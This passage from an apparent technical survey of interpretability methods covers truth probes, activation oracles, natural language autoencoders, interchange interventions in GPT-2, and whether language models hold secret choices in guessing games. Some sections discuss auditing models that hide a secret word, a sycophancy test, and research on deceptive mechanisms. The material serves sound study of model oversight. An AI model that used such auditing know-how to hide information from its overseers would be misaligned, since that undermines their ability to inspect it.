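Most of the improvement comes from training on a third class. The three-class SVM is an ordinary classifier, but unlike the mean-difference probe, it was trained on examples of "neither". sAwMIL can also abstain, which makes its results look better. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad score sAwMIL on every statement, it averages 0.96, 0.79 and 0.87 on the three datasets. The SVM, which always has to answer, averages about 0.97, 0.82 and 0.89.

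sAwMIL has a clear advantage when nobody tells the probe which token to read. On whole sentences about cities, its scores stay between 0.98 and 1.00, while the SVM's range from 0.00 to 0.92 and the mean-difference probe's from 0.00 to 0.31. It also transfers somewhat better. After training on one dataset and testing on the other two, sAwMIL averages 0.63 to 0.81 over all statements, depending on the training set. The SVM manages 0.61 to 0.77 at the last token but only 0.24 to 0.40 on whole sentences.

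To find out whether the models use these directions, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad took unfinished statements such as "The city of Riga is in" and pushed the last token's vector along a probe's truth direction, once forwards and once backwards. They recorded the change Δ in the log-probability of the correct ending and of a random ending of the same length. The quantity of interest is

β₃ = (Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ for the correct ending) − (Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ for the random ending),

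where the signs mark the direction of the push. An intervention that makes every ending more likely by the same amount therefore has no effect on β₃. They divided β₃ by the variation left unexplained in the data and ignored its sign. With the stronger of two pushes, the result was 0.439 for sAwMIL's truth direction and 0.155 for the mean-difference probe's. The effect was statistically significant in 41 of 48 combinations of model and dataset for sAwMIL, against 24 for the mean-difference probe.

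So the models' outputs depend more on the direction that sAwMIL finds. However, an older probe called TTPD, which separates truth from whether a sentence is negated, reached 0.411 but was much worse at identifying the "neither" statements. A direction can strongly affect the output and still be a poor readout for inputs to which truth doesn't apply. Because the measure ignores sign, a large effect also doesn't necessarily mean that pushing towards "true" favored the correct ending. More importantly, these experiments used only the truth directions, so they don't test whether a model uses the signal for "neither".

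### Missing knowledge or unfamiliar names

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models encode a third signal, distinct from true and false. The probes clearly detect something in the statements about invented things, but it could be the invented names themselves. Every "neither" statement contains invented names and none of the others do, so a detector for made-up words would identify this class perfectly. Transfer between datasets doesn't rule this out, because all three use invented names. The drug dataset also leaves out real drugs and diseases whose names don't appear in common collections of text, which makes the invented names even easier to tell from the real ones. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented examples need further validation as stand-ins for unknown, ambiguous or context-dependent facts.

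Even if a probe detected that a model can't determine whether a statement is true, that wouldn't show that the statement has no truth value. "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even" is either true or false, though no model can determine which. "The word Staakess has eight letters" is true, even though the name is invented. If the "neither" probe fired on the Staakess sentence but not on the one about stars, it would be detecting unfamiliar names. If it fired only on the sentence about stars, that would be good evidence that it tracks what the model can't determine.

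Training could also give the "true" and "false" probes directions that aren't opposites even if a model encoded truth and falsehood along one axis, because each probe has to separate its own class from the invented names as well. This weakens the evidence from the probes' geometry, which Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad take to show that models don't use a single axis. For example, if true statements are at (1, 1), false ones at (−1, 1) and invented names at (0, 0), truth varies only along the first axis. The SVM that separates true statements from all others then has the direction (1, 1), and the one for false statements has the direction (−1, 1), which is at right angles to the first.

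Researchers can control for unfamiliar text by comparing texts to which a model gives about the same probability. In *Phantom Paradoxes*, Bae (2026) gave four models sets of statements that refer to one another in a circle but have only one consistent solution. For example, if statement A affirms statement B, B denies C, and C denies A but affirms B, the only solution is that A and B are true and C is false. Bae fitted truth directions on simple arithmetic and used them to read the models' activations at the end of each question. The readings separated true from false no better than chance, but they worked when Bae replaced the circular references with fixed values. They also worked on non-circular versions with names altered so that each model gave the text about the same probability as the circular original, so odd wording alone could not explain the failure. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's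 third signal needs a similar test, with real but obscure places whose names are as improbable to the model as Staakess.

Unanswerable questions in ordinary words avoid the problem of invented names. SelfAware, a test set from 2023, contains 1,031 of them, including matters of taste, hypothetical cases and predictions about the future, along with 2,338 answerable questions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a linear probe at layer 15 distinguishes the two kinds with 97.4% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on each kind). This makes it more plausible that models encode something like "this has no answer", but the answerable questions come from existing quiz datasets, so the probe may be detecting a difference in style.

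The model's behavior hardly follows that distinction. It declines to answer 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and about 27% of the answerable ones. The unanswerable questions it answers lie, on average, slightly further towards the unanswerable side than those it declines. A probe can thus find a marker for a missing answer that has little or no effect on the model's behavior.

### Readouts that answer in words

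A three-class probe can only return labels that its designers thought of. An activation oracle is a language model that answers free-form questions about another model's activations, so in principle it could reply that the activations don't contain the answer. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, build one by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. They put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, followed by a question, and add an activation vector v from the other model to the oracle's own vector h at each placeholder:

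h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The rescaling keeps the direction of v and discards its length, so even a very short vector enters at full strength.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a model's instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words before or after the activations they received. In one test, the model under study had a secret word that never appeared in its text. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

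Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, point out that many answers to the training questions about instructions are hard to recover from the activations. An oracle that has to produce these answers anyway may learn to make up something plausible. Bauer and colleagues replaced these questions with ones that another language model had rated as likely to be answerable, which made the oracle less vague. Hallucination at first increased, which they attribute to the oracle making more specific claims, and fell only as they added other changes, such as feeding in activations from several layers. They also found that some oracles answer "No" to yes-or-no questions by default, so a "No" can be ambiguous. On a test for sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the original oracle was right only half the time, even though the relative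 probabilities of "Yes" and "No" separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.83.

A reliable measure of confidence would help. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five measures on the secret-word task, using four oracles and 6,000 samples for each measure and oracle. The oracles' own ratings of their confidence, from 0 to 100, were useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.53. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time. Asking the same question twenty times and measuring how often the most common answer came up worked much better, with AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.89 at a standard amount of randomness. Bauer and colleagues kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, which raised accuracy on a secret-word task from 46.6% to 94.3% but discarded four-fifths of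 the cases.

The most accurate method in the comparison by Torrielli and colleagues was forced choice, which scores each of the 20 possible words and picks the most likely one. It was right 53–65% of the time, compared with 22–43% for free text, and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96. But forced choice assumes that one of the 20 words is correct, much as a binary truth probe assumes that a statement is true or false. Every model in the test had a secret word, so an auditor can't use these results to predict the method's confidence on a model without one, where a false answer would do the most harm.

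An oracle's failure to name a word doesn't show that the word is missing from the activations either. In free text, most wrong answers named none of the 20 words, but forced choice recovered the secret in a third to a half of those cases. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) gives a more extreme example, using oracles trained on the activations of models that were hiding a word. In one setting, an ordinary oracle named the word 94% of the time, while an oracle trained on a model hiding the same word named it only 35% of the time. Probes could still decode the word inside the second oracle.

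Natural language autoencoders, which produced the explanations in Anthropic's system card, work without being asked a question. One model, the verbalizer, describes an activation vector in words, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training starts with example summaries, then rewards the verbalizer according to how close the rebuilt vector is to the original. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked the output of four publicly released autoencoders. A language model split each explanation into claims and compared them with the text that had produced the activation. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text.

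The explanations were still informative. Given only the explanations, a reader model could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Some claims that the text doesn't support may also be right about the activation, since they might describe something the model inferred. Others are clearly inventions. One source text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the explanation contains "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The verbalizer seems to have recovered that a full name was present, and perhaps roughly how it ended, but not the name itself. In Wilson's terms, the activation may have fixed the determinable without fixing the determinate, and the verbalizer made up the specific names.

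More training made this worse. When Lek and colleagues trained three autoencoders themselves, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. The reward helps to explain why, since it depends only on the rebuilt vector. A false detail costs nothing if it helps the reconstructor, and an accurate but incomplete description may earn nothing. All the vectors have length 1, so if μ is the average of the vectors that fit a description, the lowest expected squared error is

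2 − 2‖μ‖.

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. With no description, μ is zero and the error is 2. The description "left or right" rules out half the possibilities, but the remaining two also average to zero, so the error is still 2. Lek and colleagues therefore propose a different reward, in which the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the vector as well as the description. "Left or right" then helps remove the noise, so it earns some reward. In their experiments, the new reward slowed the growth of unsupported claims while keeping most of the gain in information, although it still doesn't check claims against the source text.

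## Intermediate variables that exist for only some inputs and layers

One way to add 2, 5 and 4 is to add 2 and 5 to get 7, then add 4. Another is to add 5 and 4 first, which never produces 7. A network could take either route, so "the sum of the first two numbers" might have a value in some computational states and be undefined in others. A probe can't show which route the network took, because it can return a sum that the network hasn't computed.

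Suppose a layer stores three numbers in separate coordinates, so its activation vector is h = (x, y, z). A linear probe with weights (1, 1, 0) gives x + y for every input, but the probe does the adding. This also works when the numbers don't have their own coordinates. If one linear probe reads x as a·h and another reads y as b·h, then (a + b)·h is x + y. So wherever linear probes can read two numbers, another linear probe can read their sum, whether or not the network ever adds them. A feature is *decodable* if a readout can recover it from the activations, and *computed* if the network itself has calculated it.

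Even when a network computes a feature, that feature may not affect the output. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) describe a tiny network with three hidden units, whose values are x + y, x + y + z and z. The output copies only the second unit. A probe can read x + y perfectly from the first unit, but changing that unit has no effect on the output. They found something similar in BERT, a language model they had trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another. Probes could read the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location they tried, but interventions showed that only a few of those locations held it in a form that affected the model's output.

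### Interchange interventions

To find out what a network uses, researchers change some of its activations and look at the output. *Causal abstraction* gives them something to compare the result with. It pairs the network with a simpler causal model, such as a short algorithm, and it holds if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. For the addition of three numbers, the test goes like this:

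1. Write down the algorithm: P = x + y, then output = P + z.
2. Pick a part of the network that might hold P.
3. Run both on a *base* input, say (1, 2, 3), and on a *source* input, say (4, 5, 6).
4. In the algorithm's base run, replace P with its value from the source run. P goes from 3 to 9, so the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12.
5. Run the network on the base input again, but with the chosen part taken from the source run. Check whether it also outputs 12.

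The swap in step 5 is an *interchange intervention*. Neither input has a correct total of 12, so the network is unlikely to output 12 unless the swapped part carries the 4 and the 5, or their sum, but not the 6. An output of 6 would suggest that the part has no effect, and 15 would suggest that it also carries z.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of pairs that pass:

IIA = (1/|D|) Σ 1[N_(P←s)(b) = A_(P←s)(b)],

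where the sum runs over all pairs (b, s) of base and source inputs in a test set D. N_(P←s)(b) is the network's output for b after the swap, A_(P←s)(b) is the algorithm's, and the bracket counts 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise.

Step 2 is the difficult one, because networks often spread a variable over many neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can mislead. Their example network decides whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. It has two hidden neurons,

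h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Replacing the first input's value should turn the answer into "true". But swapping h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is still "false". The neurons are just the inputs rotated by 20°, however. After rotating back, the two coordinates are x₁ and x₂, and swapping the first one gives 1.88, or "true". The first swap failed only because it used the wrong axes.

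*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) looks for the right axes automatically. It rotates the activation vector, swaps k of the rotated coordinates and rotates back. If the columns of a matrix R are k perpendicular directions of length 1, the new vector is

h_new = h_b + R Rᵀ(h_s − h_b),

which takes the part along those directions from the source and keeps everything else from the base. Training adjusts R, but not the network, until as many swaps as possible have the effect that the algorithm predicts. The experimenters choose k by hand, although *Boundless DAS*, a variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns it.

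### Partial sums in GPT-2

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used DAS to follow an addition through a network. They trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, until it correctly solved all 1,000 problems of the form "X+Y+Z=", where X, Y and Z are whole numbers from 1 to 10. Each prompt has six tokens. With 768 activations per token, each layer has 4,608 activations per prompt.

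The experiment tested seven algorithms at every layer, each with one intermediate variable P. P is one of the three input numbers in three of the algorithms, the sum of two of them in another three, and the sum of all three in the last. For each algorithm, the search was for a 256-dimensional subspace that behaved like P. Subspaces of 64 and 128 dimensions gave similar results.

Up to layer 4, the searches could find each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, they could find only the total. In between, accuracy changed gradually, and only the algorithm for the total fitted all the inputs. The best of the partial sums was x + y, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right, so it can use x but not z when it processes y.

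The algorithm in which P is the total had perfect accuracy at every layer, including layers before the network had added anything. Swapping a subspace that carries all three numbers replaces the whole problem, so the network then outputs the source input's total. Pîslar and colleagues therefore call this algorithm trivial.

Swap tests for partial sums have the same weakness. Swapping x and y together changes the output to x′ + y′ + z, where x′ and y′ are the source's numbers, and swapping their sum has the same effect. This can work even when x and y are still separate. If h = (x, y, z) and the next step adds the coordinates, swapping only the component along the single direction (1, 1, 0) also gives x′ + y′ + z. So a successful swap for x + y doesn't show that the network has already added them. If it has, x can no longer be swapped on its own. The evidence that a layer holds only the sum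 therefore includes a failed search for a way to swap x alone.

### A null value for unused variables

In the middle layers, an accuracy of, say, 70% could arise in two ways. Swaps may always work between inputs in a group that makes up about 84% of the total, and fail whenever they involve an input outside it (0.84² ≈ 0.70). This would suggest that the network computes the variable for some inputs and not for others. Or the failures may be scattered over all the inputs, which would suggest that the algorithm roughly describes what the network does on all inputs.

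Pîslar and colleagues look for the first pattern by dividing the inputs into groups and assigning each group its own algorithm. In the combined causal model, a variable has its usual value for inputs whose algorithm uses it and the null value ∅ for all others. For example, they divide the addition problems by the size of x. If x is at most 3, the model adds x and y first. If x is 4, 5 or 6, it adds y and z first. If x is larger, it computes the total directly.

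| Input | x + y | y + z | x + y + z | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5, 4) | 7 | ∅ | ∅ | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| (5, 5, 4) | ∅ | 9 | ∅ | 5 + 9 = 14 |
| (8, 5, 4) | ∅ | ∅ | 17 | 17 |

This division is a made-up example to show what ∅ means, and nobody has found that GPT-2 treats small and large numbers this way. For (2, 5, 4), the partial sum x + y is 7 and the variable for the direct total is ∅. The network still outputs 11, so ∅ means only that the total isn't the intermediate variable at that layer. For (8, 5, 4), the direct total is 17 and the partial sum is ∅. If x and y are stored separately at that layer, a linear probe could still return 13, the correct value of x + y, even though that sum isn't a step in the model's computation.

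∅ marks the "not computed" kind of undefined value described earlier. It is part of the researchers' causal model, and the network need not contain anything that represents it.

### Trading strength for faithfulness

To find a real division, Pîslar and colleagues treated the inputs as points in a graph. They connected two inputs if swaps between them succeeded, and gave the connection half weight if only one direction worked. For each algorithm, they then collected inputs, starting with the best connected, for as long as the average success within the set stayed above a chosen threshold. They assigned the largest set to its algorithm and repeated the procedure on the remaining inputs. They assigned any inputs left at the end to the trivial algorithm.

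They call the threshold *faithfulness*. *Strength* is the share of inputs that have a non-trivial algorithm:

strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial algorithm / all inputs).

Assigning every input to the trivial algorithm gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength, because that algorithm doesn't specify how the network reaches its answer. Using x + y for every input instead gives full strength but includes all the failed swaps. At layer 7 of the addition network, combined models covered more inputs than single ones when the threshold was between 90% and 100%, but the difference disappeared at 80%.

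The second task was logic. Each problem has the form

OP₁(OP₂(X) B OP₃(Y)),

where X and Y are true or false, B is "and" or "or", and each OP either negates what follows or leaves it alone. That makes 64 problems. At layer 10, no single algorithm covered more than about half of them with 100% faithfulness. Combinations that included X′, the value of OP₂(X), covered 75%. A combination of OP₂ with V, the value of OP₁(OP₂(X)), covered 88%.

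These percentages need a baseline, because a swap that does nothing can also pass the test. X is true in 32 of the 64 problems. Swapping X between any two of those 32 replaces "true" with "true", so the algorithm predicts no change, and a subspace with no effect on the output would pass every test on them. If X′ is also assigned such a subspace, it can cover the 16 problems in which X is false but X′ is true, which brings the total to 48 of 64, or 75%. The results of 50% and 75% are therefore no better than subspaces with no effect could achieve. The result of 88%, or 56 problems, is better, because two such subspaces could cover at most 48 problems in that case too.

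Overall accuracy needs the same correction. Over all pairs of logic problems, a subspace with no effect would score about 75% for X, because X differs in only half of the pairs, and that difference changes the answer only half the time. The 80% threshold, at which each algorithm alone covered all 64 problems, is only slightly higher. The addition task is much harder to pass by chance. Each value of x occurs in only 100 of the 1,000 problems, and no value of x + y occurs in more, so a subspace with no effect could cover at most 10% of the inputs with full faithfulness.

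Geiger, Lu and colleagues had partly guarded against this in 2021, when they looked for the largest set of inputs on which every swap succeeded. They required the set to contain at least one pair for which the algorithm predicts that the swap changes the output, and they calculated success rates only from such pairs. Restricting the success rates is the better safeguard, because one informative pair in a large set is weak evidence.

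### Groups chosen after the fact

Pîslar and colleagues grouped the inputs by which swaps had succeeded, then measured success within the groups. Choosing inputs this way is bound to improve the results somewhat. The searches had also trained on pairs from the same 1,000 addition problems, so the study doesn't show that the grouping would hold for new inputs.

It scores only swaps within a group, so it also never tests what happens when the source has the null value ∅ for the variable. In the illustrative model, one could test this by taking (2, 5, 4) as the base and (8, 5, 1) as the source, and swapping the subspace for x + y. If the network then output 17, which is 8 + 5 + 4, the subspace would have carried the sum 13 for the source too, and ∅ would be wrong. If the output stayed at 11 or bore no relation to 13, that would support ∅.

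Li, Tan and colleagues, including Geiger, address both problems in *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026). They sort inputs in a similar way, but they also measure swaps between groups and train classifiers to predict which group an unseen input belongs to. In one test, they gave the language model Gemma-2-2B ten short statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model uses the position of the relevant statement to find the answer. At layer 15, only 24% of input pairs passed in both directions. The inputs that passed with one another were mostly those with a question about one of the first three statements or the last one.

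This pattern held on new inputs. When the researchers selected unseen prompts by position alone, 90% of swaps among them succeeded. When a classifier selected the prompts using features from a sparse autoencoder, 98% succeeded. One can therefore predict whether the position variable works for a given input before intervening, which makes it hard to dismiss the groups as a product of selection. The model may still have a position variable for the middle statements, but encode those positions too imprecisely for a swap to pick out the right statement.

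Li, Tan and colleagues also searched Llama-3.1-8B for a subspace that represents the language people speak in a city, but only 14.3% of swaps worked on held-out examples. Sorting the inputs produced a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking ones, each with an accuracy of about 98%. But swapping English for English shouldn't change anything, so even a subspace that had no effect on the language would score well within these groups. They conclude that the subspace does not represent language in general.

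Restricting the inputs can also make different variables impossible to tell apart. In one logic task, a network was trained to compute (o₁ and o₂) or o₃, and one location in it seemed to hold the final answer, with an accuracy of 78%. But the activation swaps worked mainly for inputs where "o₁ and o₂" was false. The final answer equals o₃ for those inputs, and the location actually held o₃. Similarly, X′ equals X in half of Pîslar and colleagues' logic problems, so on those problems an alignment that had found only X would look like one for X′.

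### What large subspaces can hide

A 256-dimensional subspace can hold much more than one variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested a BERT model on pairs of sentences differing in one word, and found a subspace of this size that behaved perfectly like a variable for whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". But a smaller part of that subspace behaved like a variable for the identity of the first word, with 98% accuracy. The subspace held the two words, from which the network could still compute the relation later.

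The result was different for a small network that judged whether two pairs of objects matched. It had a subspace for "the first two objects are the same", and searching that subspace for the first object's identity did no better than chance, at about 51%. The network appears to have computed the relation and dropped the objects from that subspace. The same test on GPT-2 would help show whether its subspaces for x + y hold a sum or just x and y. The test wouldn't catch every case, because the single direction (1, 1, 0) in the earlier example contains neither number separately.

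A search is also more likely to succeed by exploiting accidental structure in a large network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which solved the matching task no better than chance. The search failed in small networks, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. Accidental structure is less of a concern in Pîslar and colleagues' study, because 64 dimensions worked about as well as 256, but 64 are still more than enough to represent three small numbers.

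### What a failed search can show

If a search finds no subspace for x + y, the network may not have computed the sum, or it may have added z already. It may also have stored the sum in a form that the search can't find, as in the two-neuron network, where swapping neurons fails but a rotation succeeds. DAS covers all rotations, but it would miss a variable whose encoding is curved or changes from one input to the next. Pîslar and colleagues found x, y and z in the early layers with the same method, which is a useful control. It shows that the method can find numbers in this network, but later layers may encode them differently.

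Making the search even slightly more flexible can produce false discoveries. With no limit on flexibility, a search can match any network to any algorithm, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows. In *Parasite Features* (2026), Sutter, Yao and colleagues studied how Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers. The textbook method has a variable for whether to carry a one. Removing the carry from 27 + 64, for instance, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches limited to rotations had failed to find this variable. When Sutter and colleagues also let the search stretch and skew two of the rotated coordinates, it found a subspace in which swaps had the predicted effect.

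The model hardly needs that subspace, though. Removing it lowered accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random subspaces of the same size left accuracy at 99.1%. The search had combined two unrelated directions. One separates problems with a carry from problems without one, and the other adds 10 to the answer or subtracts 10 from it. Linking them makes the first appear to control the second. Sutter and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature*. They even produced one for a rule that doesn't exist in English, that a feminine subject takes a plural verb.

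The search for a carry variable first failed and then produced a misleading success, and neither result settles whether the model has one. Sutter and colleagues point out that the model may still represent the carry in a non-linear way. They also note that language models can compensate for missing parts, so a small drop in accuracy after removing a subspace is strong evidence that the model doesn't use it, but not proof.

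A failed search for a variable is more convincing with an explanation of how the network computes its answer without it. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, offer a partial explanation for ordinary language models, rather than models trained on a toy task. They gave Llama 3 (3B) two-step problems, such as finding the opposite of a word and translating it into Spanish, or going from a film to its director and then to the director's year of birth. At each layer, they used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to intermediate activations to see which words they make most likely.

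When the task was to give a word's opposite in Spanish, the intermediate word usually appeared before the answer. For "bogus", the steps are "authentic" and then "auténtico". For films, the director's name left no detectable trace, even when the model gave the right year and could answer both steps separately. The score for the intermediate word runs from near 0 to 1, where 1 means it was the model's top candidate at some layer. In 82% of all examples, the score was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. This looks more like two ways of solving the problems than one process that leaves a stronger or weaker trace. Two similar arithmetic tasks, adding 10 then doubling and adding 100 then doubling, also left different traces.

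The logit lens can miss an intermediate value that isn't encoded in the directions the model uses for output words. But Khandelwal and Pavlick obtained similar results with a second decoding method and with interventions. They also found a likely reason for the difference. In some tasks, adding one fixed vector to the representation of the input roughly gives the representation of the final answer. The better this shortcut worked for a task, the weaker the trace of the intermediate step (r² = 0.65 across tasks). A model that can get from the film to the year in one step doesn't need to compute the director, so in those cases it is more plausible that the model didn't compute the intermediate value than that the methods failed to find it.

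## Secret choices and several candidate answers at once

In a game of twenty questions, a person normally chooses an object before the first question, but a language model can reply "OK, I've thought of one" without having chosen anything. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds argue that the model usually hasn't. Each answer in the game rules out some objects. They describe the objects that still fit as being in superposition, and say the model never commits to one. If they are right, the value of "the object the model is thinking of" is uncommitted, because the model's state leaves several candidates open.

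*Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which describes a classroom version of the game, compares this with a party trick that the physicist John Wheeler called the surprise version of twenty questions. The players secretly agree not to pick a word, and each only has to give an answer that fits all the earlier ones. The guesser eventually arrives at a word that nobody chose.

### The same transcript gives the same state

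The argument that a model hasn't made a secret choice doesn't depend on any theory of what models represent. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gives a version that goes roughly like this:

1. A model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so the tokens it has processed determine its computational state.
2. A user asks the model to choose a number from 1 to 10 in secret and to reply only "DONE". The model replies "DONE". Every run of this conversation now contains the same tokens, so every run is in the same state.
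3. The user asks which number it chose. The model assigns a probability to each possible reply, and random sampling picks one. The reply is 3 in one run and 7 in another.
4. Before that sampling, the two runs did not differ at all. So the first can't have contained a choice of 3 while the second contained a choice of 7.

Shkolnikov calls the mistake of inferring an earlier choice from a later report "deferred commitment". The mistake is easy to see when replies are sampled randomly, but a similar problem arises even if the model always replies 7. The question adds tokens, which produce a new state, and the model may have settled on 7 only while processing those tokens.

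The argument rules out only a choice that differs between runs. The state after "DONE" might still encode 7 every time, just as a person might always pick 7. To check whether the request to choose produces this preference, one could run a second prompt that lists the same numbers without asking for a choice, then replace the original activations with those from the second prompt before the question arrives. If the preference for 7 remained, the request probably didn't produce it.

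The argument also requires the transcripts to match exactly. If a model can word its reply freely, it might write "Ready!" in one run and "Got one, and it's tricky!" in another. The two runs are then in different states, and that difference could in principle encode a choice.

### Choosing a number in secret

Shkolnikov tested two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt listed ten two-digit numbers, labeled 0 to 9, and told the model to choose one secretly and respond only with "DONE". The software wrote the "DONE" and the model's answers to the yes-or-no questions that followed, so the transcript was the same in every run. When the software then asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. In another version, the system prompt included the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8". Both models then gave about 99.9% of their answer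 probability to option 8. When asked for the number instead of its label, they were right in all 160 cases.

The spread of answers is also evidence against the same choice being made in every run. If the state had encoded a single option and the question had retrieved it, the answers would have clustered on that option. The state could still encode an option that the question does not retrieve, but that option would not affect the game.

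In the version with a stated choice, option 8 was written in the model's context and was secret only from the other player. The result therefore shows that the models can look up a number and keep using it, but not that they can hold one they have never written down.

These results bear on an earlier study by Luo, Xu and colleagues, *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026). The researchers had models play guessing games about numbers and entities, split the conversation at several points, and asked at each point what the secret was. The answers changed as the game went on, which they interpreted as drift in the model's internal belief. Shkolnikov found similar drift when the prompt didn't state a choice, with successive answers of 3, 7, 1 and 8 in one illustration. When the prompt stated option 8, the drift fell to essentially zero. So drifting answers aren't evidence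 that the model held a belief and then changed it.

The answer the model would give if asked does change during these games. For any given wording of the question, the state at each point determines a probability for every answer, and a new turn can shift those probabilities. In Shkolnikov's main set-up, there was good reason for them to shift, because two of the five scripted questions eliminated options until only option 8 fitted the replies. A model that names option 8 at that point may simply have worked it out from the transcript, as the guesser does in Wheeler's game.

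A choice becomes stable once it is in the text. When Shkolnikov sampled an answer and left it in the conversation, the models stuck to it in about 99% of the branches. They also gave reasons for having chosen it, although the answer came from sampling.

### A theorem about Hangman

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, try to turn the problem into a theorem. In Hangman, a host thinks of a word and shows one blank for each letter. The player guesses letters, and the host fills in the blanks where they occur. Let H_(t−1) be everything the two sides have said before turn t, and x_t the player's next message. A *public-only agent* draws its reply y_t from a distribution that depends on nothing else:

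y_t ~ π(· | H_(t−1), x_t).

For a secret word s, the rules determine the correct reply, R(s, H_(t−1), x_t). Baldelli and colleagues define two goals for a good host. *Hidden-state consistency* means that, for some fixed secret s, every reply is correct for s. *Public underdetermination* means that, until the rules determine the secret, the conversation also fits at least one other word. The theorem states that no public-only agent can guarantee both.

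The proof uses a point in the game where two secrets are still possible. Suppose the player has guessed E and the board is "_ _ _ _ E _", which fits both GARDEN and WINTER. The player now guesses A. If the secret is GARDEN, the host has to fill in the second blank. If it is WINTER, the host has to say that there is no A. But the conversation so far is the same in both cases, so a public-only agent draws its reply from the same distribution, which can't give the correct reply with certainty in both.

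Suppose an agent plays every game with the word PLANET. It needs only the rules, the conversation and this built-in word, so it is a public-only agent. Its replies are always correct for PLANET, so it has hidden-state consistency. After the guess of E, its board also fits GARDEN and WINTER, and other words can remain possible until PLANET is the only one the rules allow, so it also has public underdetermination. The agent satisfies both definitions, so the theorem as stated is false.

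The proof goes wrong when it considers what the agent must do if the secret is WINTER, because this agent's secret is never WINTER. An extra assumption repairs it: the same conversation must be able to occur with different secrets, and the agent must reply correctly for whichever one it chose. Write S for the chosen secret, and suppose that s and s′ both have a positive probability given H_(t−1), and that x_t is a guess for which they require different replies. Correct play then requires

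P(y_t = R(s, H_(t−1), x_t) | S = s) = 1 and P(y_t = R(s, H_(t−1), x_t) | S = s′) = 0,

with both probabilities taken given the conversation so far. A public-only agent's reply can't depend on S once the conversation is fixed, so the two probabilities would have to be equal, which is a contradiction.

Baldelli and colleagues probably had this assumption in mind, since they describe the agent as privately choosing a secret. Under this assumption, the theorem leads to the same conclusion as the argument from identical transcripts. A state that depends only on the visible text can't record a choice that the text leaves open. It can still encode a definite secret if the secret is the same every time or is determined by the text, for example by a rule that picks a word based on the player's opening message.

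The agent that always picks PLANET is plausible. When Baldelli and colleagues asked models to reveal their secret words, GPT-OSS-120B's most common answer was "planet" and GPT-OSS-20B's was "python".

### Asking about several words in parallel

To test models, Baldelli and colleagues copied the conversation after four turns. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its secret. In each of five others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word. All five words fitted the game so far, and one was the word the model had revealed. To pass, the model had to say yes to that word and no to the other four, without having given the secret away earlier. A second task replaced the secret word with a medical condition and the letters with questions about symptoms.

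The table gives the lowest and highest pass rates among four models, two from the GPT-OSS family and two from the Qwen3 family. Each model played 50 games per task. The second row covers four existing memory systems, which retrieve notes on earlier parts of the conversation.

| What the agent has besides the conversation | Hangman | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Retrieved notes | 0–14% | 0–50% |
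| All its earlier hidden reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Short private notes, rewritten every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The low figures for diagnosis in the last two rows come from Qwen3-32B. Without private memory, this model tended to fail the task by naming the condition during the conversation, so its low scores don't necessarily mean it lost track of the secret.

A simple calculation helps in reading the first two rows. Suppose a model has no secret and treats the five candidates alike, saying yes to each with probability p. Its chance of passing is

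p(1 − p)⁴,

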